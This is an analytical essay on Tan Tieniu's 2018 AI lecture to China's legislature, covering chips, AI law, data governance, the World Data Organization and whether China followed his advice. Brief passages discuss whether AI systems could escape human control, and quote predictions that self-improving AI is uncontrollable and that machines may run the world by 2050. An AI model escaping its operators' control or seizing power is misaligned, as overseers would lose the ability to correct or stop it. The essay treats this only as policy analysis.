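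Tan's third recommendation was an "independent and controllable" technology base. American companies led in chips, operating systems, open-source software and cloud services, and Tan warned of the risk by citing ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, whose case he called a disaster that China must not repeat. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying ZTE because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE had to halt its main operations. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine and replace its management. Tan wanted China to develop technologies such as low-energy chips, machine learning platforms and brain-computer interfaces at home, and to have more say in international standards.

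"Controllable" here means that China, rather than a foreign supplier or government, controls the technology, and does not refer to the behaviour of AI systems. The usual Chinese phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). Xi used the phrase about AI hardware and software as recently as April 2025, according to the official account of another Politburo session.

Tan's fourth recommendation was better coordination, because universities, companies and government worked separately and shared too little data. He wanted a system that joined "military, government, industry, academia, research, and applications". He had also included civil-military integration, the sharing of technology and resources between civilian and military work, in the independent technology base. Both times he presented it as a way to innovate faster, and he praised the United States for doing it well. He noted that the major military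 powers were competing to develop "intelligentized" weapons but proposed no limits on them. Such limits could be discussed in official circles at the time. CNAS cites a September 2018 white paper in which CAICT, the institute whose company figures Tan used, urged the government to avoid an AI arms race.

The fifth recommendation was about people. China lacked experienced AI specialists. Its schools were due to start teaching AI under the 2017 plan but lacked textbooks, equipment and trained teachers.

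Under his sixth heading, "shared global governance", Tan argued that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Rich countries held the most valuable parts of the supply chain, and robots might let them bring manufacturing home from countries with cheap labour. He said China was the only developing country with a chance of leading in AI, so it should build open, low-cost platforms and export its products to Asia, Africa and South America, in line with the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment. It should avoid the "trade bullying" of "some countries", by which he plainly meant the United States.

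The economic worry is serious, but the proposal contains little governance. Tan suggested no treaty, institution or common rule, and most of what he described is export policy. The proposal also conflicts with his advice on ZTE, because if China is unwise to depend on American platforms, an African government has the same reason to be wary of Chinese ones.

Tan's recommendation on law was the one most directly aimed at the legislators. He said that China lagged in AI regulation and risk management, which might hold back the technology itself. He asked for research on legislation, for new laws and for an "open, and transparent" system of supervision. Earlier in the lecture he had raised questions for legislators: whether an AI system could be a legal person, who owns what it creates, and how to deal with bias, privacy and driverless cars. He did not rank these questions, suggest answers or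 say which agency should be in charge.

A month later, on 24 November, senior legislators told the NPC's committees to begin research on AI law as soon as possible. They took their direction from Xi's speech, according to Xinhua's *Senior legislators discuss legislative work to foster, regulate AI development* (2018), which does not mention Tan. Xi had also called for such research, so it is impossible to say whether the lecture made any difference.

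Finally, Tan called for research on the social effects of AI, including employment and national security, and for regular contact between scientists and ethicists. He also wanted to "eliminate the public's misunderstanding of and panic towards AI", although the research might find some of that worry justified.

### What he said about risk

Tan sorted opinion on AI into an "angel camp", which expects a new industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war. He then cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that researchers from 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, had published that February. The report covers a narrower set of dangers than the devil camp fears, examining how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI for hacking, physical attacks or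 political manipulation, and how to prevent it.

Later in the lecture, Tan gives his own list of dangers. In English, they are "loss of control over security", losses of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy, and the risk of a speculative bubble. The first item could easily mislead an English reader. It most likely translates *anquan shikong* (安全失控), in which *shikong* means "out of control" and *anquan* is as ambiguous as it is in the title of Tan's public security grant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writers have no settled definition of *shikong* for AI. The term can mean that a system stops following its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it.

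Tan was probably warning legislators that accidents, crime or threats to public order could get out of control, though he may have meant that AI systems could escape human control. The other items on the list are all forms of social disorder, and none of the examples that follow involves a system resisting its operators. Those examples include a European proposal to give robots legal status and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

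The list was also politically safe. Tan opened the lecture with Xi's letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that September and quoted Xi's hopes for the economy and public services. In the same letter, Xi named law, security, employment, ethics and governance as areas where AI was raising new issues, according to Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018).

Tan was much less receptive to fears about more powerful AI. He said misconceptions would harm the field, and his examples included the beliefs that AI was about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years, with humans as their slaves. The second belief is easy to reject, but rejecting it does not settle whether very capable systems might be hard to control, or whether researchers should prepare for them. Tan's only argument was that general AI was at an early stage, which bears on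 when the problem might arise, not on how serious it would be.

Tan's own examples weaken his argument here. When he urged China to catch up on regulation, he cited OpenAI and the 23 Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had drawn up in California in 2017. The signatories agreed that people should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, and should plan for catastrophic or existential risks with an effort that matches their likely impact. Tan mentioned neither point and described the principles as an attempt to "seize a key moment" in regulation, as if they were mainly a way to compete over who writes the rules.

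Other prominent people in China took these risks more seriously. CNAS quotes Fu Ying, vice-chair of the NPC's Foreign Affairs Committee, telling a conference in July 2018 that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed on the "threat of the new [AI] technology to mankind". Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, cites the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who wrote at length about long-term AI safety, and Zhou Zhihua, a leading researcher at Nanjing University, who argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. Tan could therefore have raised the subject without breaking a taboo, and he probably meant his dismissal of it.

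Foreign analysts who read the lecture in 2018 were more interested in competition. CCAS highlighted Tan's calls for home-grown technology and for exports to developing countries, but left out the risks and the recommendation on law. DigiChina translated the full text, but its headline described it as what Chinese officials were hearing about "AI Competition and Policy".

### Speed and control

Tan ended by urging China to "run at top speed to win the Intelligence Era". He had also said that China must first make AI secure, controllable and reliable to benefit from it. He saw no conflict between the two, because he thought clear rules would encourage innovation and their absence would eventually slow the industry down. His appeal for realism also supports growth, since a bubble that bursts can set a field back by years.

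For specialized AI this is a reasonable answer. A carmaker can invest in driverless cars with more confidence once the law settles who pays for a crash, and patients will more readily accept a diagnostic program that has been tested. The answer fails when a precaution slows development and a rival does not take it. A country racing for leadership then has to decide whether to wait, and Tan did not tell legislators which dangers would justify a delay or who could order one. His belief that general AI was far off made this omission easier to defend, because a government can correct most of the harms he had in mind after they appear.

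## His later statements and what became of the lecture's advice

Less than four months after the lecture, Tan published an essay on the past, present and future of AI in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In it, he kept close to the lecture and repeated that general AI was at an early stage. His public remarks of 2026 are shorter, and he now has an international data organisation to promote.

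### Data, regulation and risk

After his election as WDO chairman in March 2026, Tan told China Central Television (CCTV) that traditional trade and investment were producing less and less growth while the digital economy flourished. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he said the AI boom's most significant feature was that it was "data-driven", and that the world needed a recognised international platform to make fuller use of data.

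In 2018 Tan treated data as one of three ingredients, alongside algorithms and computing power. He also listed the labour of collecting and labelling examples by hand among the weaknesses of deep learning. Language models have since removed much of that labour, because they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of ordinary text. They also need far more data than earlier systems did, so his new emphasis partly reflects the change in technology, and it also suits his new job.

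Tan's attention has moved from China's laws to the differences between countries' laws. In 2018 he wanted China to legislate on AI and to have more say in international standards. The organisation he now chairs sees differences between national data policies as a barrier that should be lowered. The two positions are compatible, since a country can pass its own laws while seeking common rules with others.

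The lecture is still Tan's clearest known statement on extreme risks from AI. He did not raise them in the CCTV interview, going by the Academy's account, or in his published remarks at an internet conference in Wuzhen that November. Both occasions were about data, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks now. He may still regard such fears as a misconception, or he may have changed his mind and had no reason to say so.

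### What the World Data Organization does

According to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service, the WDO calls itself a professional, non-governmental and non-profit body set up voluntarily by organisations and individuals in the data sector. Cheng (2026) reported in *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* that it wants to be an influential global hub for data governance by about 2030. Its stated aims are to reconcile national data rules, reduce multinational companies' compliance costs, and help developing countries build their skills.

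China's own rules on sending data abroad are a good example of what a company has to comply with. In *Nigel Cory Testimony*, given to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) ranked them among the most restrictive in the world. Under rules from March 2024, a foreign retailer in China can send the ordinary customer records of 60,000 people a year to its head office for market research without special steps. For 400,000 people it needs a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator. For 2 million it needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If the authorities class the records as "important data", a term the law does not define precisely, the retailer needs the assessment however few people they cover.

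The 2024 rules relaxed the requirement for an assessment, which had previously begun at 100,000 people. Several free trade zones have also published "negative lists" and let companies export any data not on them. But Cory argued that Beijing's strategy remains to "control the outflow, expand the inflow". Chinese authorities can demand data that Chinese companies hold overseas, while nobody in China may give stored data to a foreign court or police force without approval. Cory acknowledged that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum doubts that the intelligence law obliges companies to gather information, but replied that China has no independent court that could stop an official who asked for more.

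The WDO could therefore give foreign companies a way to press for looser Chinese rules, or it could encourage other countries to accept China's system as equivalent to their own. The law firm Alston & Bird sees the WDO as a possible alternative to the EU's "adequacy" decisions, which let personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the EU considers good enough. OODA Loop's *Why China's Push to Shape Global Data Rules*, a more hostile commentary, treats the organisation as part of a Chinese effort to become the centre of global data governance.

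SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”*, a notice from a European standards project in China, uses a nickname that overstates the WDO's powers. The World Trade Organization's members are governments (apart from the EU and a few customs territories), and they accept binding rules and can retaliate with the WTO's permission when another member breaks them. The WDO's members are mostly companies, universities and other institutions, and Cory noted that it will not make binding rules. It could still have influence, because voluntary technical standards often become compulsory in practice once large buyers ask for them, and a government with no data law may copy an existing model.

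### Its committees and the DONA agreement

CCTV reported on 17 September 2026 that the WDO had set up five specialised committees, on healthcare, digital shipping and trade, open-source data communities, data cooperation between China and Southeast Asia, and energy. The council had decided to create them, but the secretariat still had to organise each one. The shipping committee formally started on 30 October and the healthcare committee in November.

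The shipping committee has the more concrete aim of getting countries to recognise each other's electronic documents. One such document is an exporter's bill of lading, which entitles its holder to collect the cargo. Traditionally, a paper bill is sent from seller to bank to buyer. An electronic bill can be sent in seconds, but only if the law and the computer systems at both ends accept it. The committee has seven working groups, on subjects that include blockchain, commodities trading and AI. Xinhua reported that the committee's lead organisation is Shanghai Data Group, a city-owned company that already runs a cross-border service for Hong Kong and 11 mainland provinces and cities. One declared goal is a "Chinese solution" that others can copy.

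The healthcare committee's founders include Beijing Data Group and Peking University's medical school. The committee has ten working groups and plans to write standards, test and certify products, and train people in developing countries. According to Gao Kang's report on the launch, an official of China's National Data Administration promised the state's support.

On 4 November the WDO signed a memorandum of understanding with the DONA Foundation in Geneva, which oversees the Handle System. The system gives digital objects permanent names, called handles. Each handle has a prefix identifying the organisation that issued it and a suffix identifying the object. To find the object, a computer queries a global registry for the server responsible for the prefix, then queries that server for the object's current location. If the object moves, its owner updates one record and the name still works.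 The DOI numbers on scientific papers use this system. It could be useful for trade documents or medical datasets that pass between many databases, although a permanent name does not determine who may read them.

Gao Kang (2026), in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*, wrote that the World Data Organization (WDO) and the DONA Foundation will cooperate on connecting data infrastructure, international standards, new technology and training. Tan said the five committees would help more people and organisations share in digital development. The Cyberspace Administration and the state-owned National Data Group jointly hosted the forum where he spoke. The WDO's claim to be non-governmental may be correct as a description of its legal form, but its independence is open to question because it shared the platform with the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that decides which data may leave China.

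### Members and a sanctioned chairman

The size of the WDO is unclear. The Academy's notice of April 2026 gave over 200 members from more than 40 countries, and Cory dated the same figure to the founding assembly. Xinhua's October report gave *baiyu jia* (百余家), "a hundred-odd", which would be a strange way to describe more than 200. *Jia* counts organisations, so Xinhua may have left out individual members, but this is a guess, and the Academy's notice mentions no individuals. The healthcare committee alone brought together nearly a hundred institutions, though some may not belong to the WDO. The share of members from outside China would be a better measure of how international the organisation is than either total.

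The US sanctions on Tan are a practical complication for the WDO. OFAC's general guidance is that sanctions on a person do not extend to an organisation merely because he runs it, so an American company could probably join the WDO. But it could not sign a contract with Tan, even if he were acting for the WDO, and would have to deal with another officer, such as the secretary-general, Yang Jie. The sanctions make Tan an awkward choice for a body that promises to lower multinationals' compliance costs, because they give the companies' lawyers more to check.

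There is still a case for choosing Tan. He has led international scientific societies, knows AI and has dealt with foreign institutions for most of his career. Beijing also considers the sanctions unlawful, and passing him over because of them would have given them an effect inside China. Muhammadou Kah, chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, addressed the founding assembly, so the sanctions on Tan did not keep every prominent foreigner away.

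### Sun Ninghui's lecture of 2024

On 26 April 2024 the NPC Standing Committee heard another lecture on AI, from Sun Ninghui, a specialist in computer architecture (not Tan's co-author Zhenan Sun). When Tan warned the committee about imported chips, the example was ZTE, a single company. By the time Sun Ninghui spoke, the US government had barred sales to all of China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then among the best chips for training AI.

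The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* summarises the three paths that he described:

| Path | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay compatible with American-led systems | Practical, since the tools exist | Washington can restrict access |
| Build a closed Chinese system | Suits sectors such as the military and the courts | Hard to expand or sell abroad |
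| Build an open system with foreign partners | Breaks monopolies and lowers the cost of entry | China must help build the tools and attract partners |

He preferred the third and gave RISC-V as an example. RISC-V is a published set of basic processor instructions, and anyone may design a chip around it without paying for a licence. Nvidia's chips are also hard to replace because programmers have spent years writing AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming tools, and much of that work needs rewriting or translating before it runs well on a rival's product. Sun Ninghui thought China's equivalent tools were at an early stage.

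His advice is more specific than Tan's call for an "independent and controllable" base, and it deals better with the danger of isolation. But an open design is not enough, because China also needs factories that can make advanced chips in quantity, and American controls restrict the equipment for those factories too.

His view of risk was narrower than Tan's. According to The Diplomat, he worried most about false or politically sensitive output, deepfakes, fake news sites and how easily adversaries could manipulate AI systems. Tan had also raised employment, bias, ownership and the legal status of machines. Both treated AI mainly as a threat to social order, though officially "incorrect" answers from a model are as much a problem for censors as for the public.

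### Is general AI still far off?

Tan never gave a date for general AI, so his statement about it is hard to refute, but his description of the technology is easier to check. He had called the systems of 2018 very weak at abstraction and reasoning, but language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The same model can also write software, interpret a photograph and explain a contract, so his sharp distinction between specialized and general AI no longer holds for work done on a computer.

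Tan's position is stronger for machines in the physical world. He had said that general intelligence "in any real environment" would need medium- and long-term work, and robots still fall short of that. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), said in June 2026 that robots might reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, provided that researchers solved problems with physical common sense and energy use. In the same interview, 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he said that the "world models" robots need, which are internal representations of how things behave, were still at an early stage. The essay *AI歷史的重要里程碑* (2026) reports that many people expect general AI within a few years. That forecast could be wrong, but Tan had counted people who expected general AI "very quickly" among those with excessive hopes.

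Opinion in China has also become more open to the fears he dismissed. Huang called AI that improves itself "feasible but uncontrollable", though he did not want to exaggerate the danger and thought that people and AI might coexist rationally. At BAAI's conference the same month, the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie predicted that machine intelligence would surpass people and run the world by 2050, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). In 2018 Tan called a similar belief, that robots would rule within 30 years, a misconception. Diffie is not an AI researcher and his date is a guess. As a precaution, he proposed stating exactly what a program must do and then proving mathematically that it does so.

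### Were imported chips a danger?

Events have clearly supported Tan on chips. The US controls of October 2022 had some of the same effects on China's AI industry as the earlier ban had on ZTE, and later rounds closed gaps that Nvidia had used to sell slower versions of its chips. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese laboratories, though they have still produced strong models.

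Huawei's Ascend chips now give those laboratories a domestic option. China has reduced the dependence Tan described but not ended it, because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Sun Ninghui's third path has made some progress on software, the other half of the problem. BAAI's FlagOS 2.1, a common software layer for AI, works with 32 chips from 18 makers, so developers need not start again for each chip, though the number of supported chips does not measure how fast models run on them. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, reported in mid-2026 on a five-year government plan to put 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) into a national network of computing hubs. How far the plan makes China independent will depend on whose chips the hubs use.

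### Does the law still lag?

China has legislated a good deal since Tan complained about the lag. In 2021 the NPC Standing Committee passed the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies then issued rules on recommendation algorithms (in force from 2022), deepfakes and generative AI (both from 2023), and labelling AI-made content (from September 2025). A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

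In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, key algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. This combination of promotion and control is very close to Tan's. But the article mostly sets tasks for the state, and does not specify which tests a developer should run or when to withhold a model.

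China had binding national rules on generative AI before most countries, so Tan's complaint no longer applies to that field. But it still had no comprehensive AI law when the amendment took effect, and some of the questions he put to legislators have gone to judges instead. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided that a man who had made a picture with an AI program owned the copyright because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own intellectual effort, though another court could weigh such choices differently.

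Tan had also asked for "open, and transparent" supervision. China has done less well on this, for example in the dispute over "important data". Under the 2024 rules, companies must identify such data themselves, but they need not apply for an assessment unless the authorities have notified them or published the classification. Cory complained that this leaves regulators free to interpret the rule as they like.

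### Why a match does not prove influence

China has done much of what Tan recommended on chips and law, but it had begun or planned most of it before his lecture on 26 October 2018. His list of "core-, high-, and foundational" technologies used the name of a state programme for electronic components, high-end chips and basic software that dates from 2006. The 2017 AI plan had set 2025 as the date for an initial system of AI laws and ethical rules.

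Later events also explain the timing better than the lecture does. The export controls made domestic chips urgent, and the rules on generative AI came within a year of ChatGPT's release. Similarly, Sun Ninghui called for a national computing network in 2024, and the government's 2026 plan fits his advice, but Beijing had already approved a scheme of linked computing hubs in early 2022.

Better evidence of influence would be a drafting record that cites Tan, a legislator who remembers changing a bill because of him, or a policy with a feature that only he had proposed. Without such evidence, the lecture can be credited at most with making Standing Committee members more familiar with ideas the government already favoured. That may have helped later bills advance, but nobody could measure the effect from the laws themselves.
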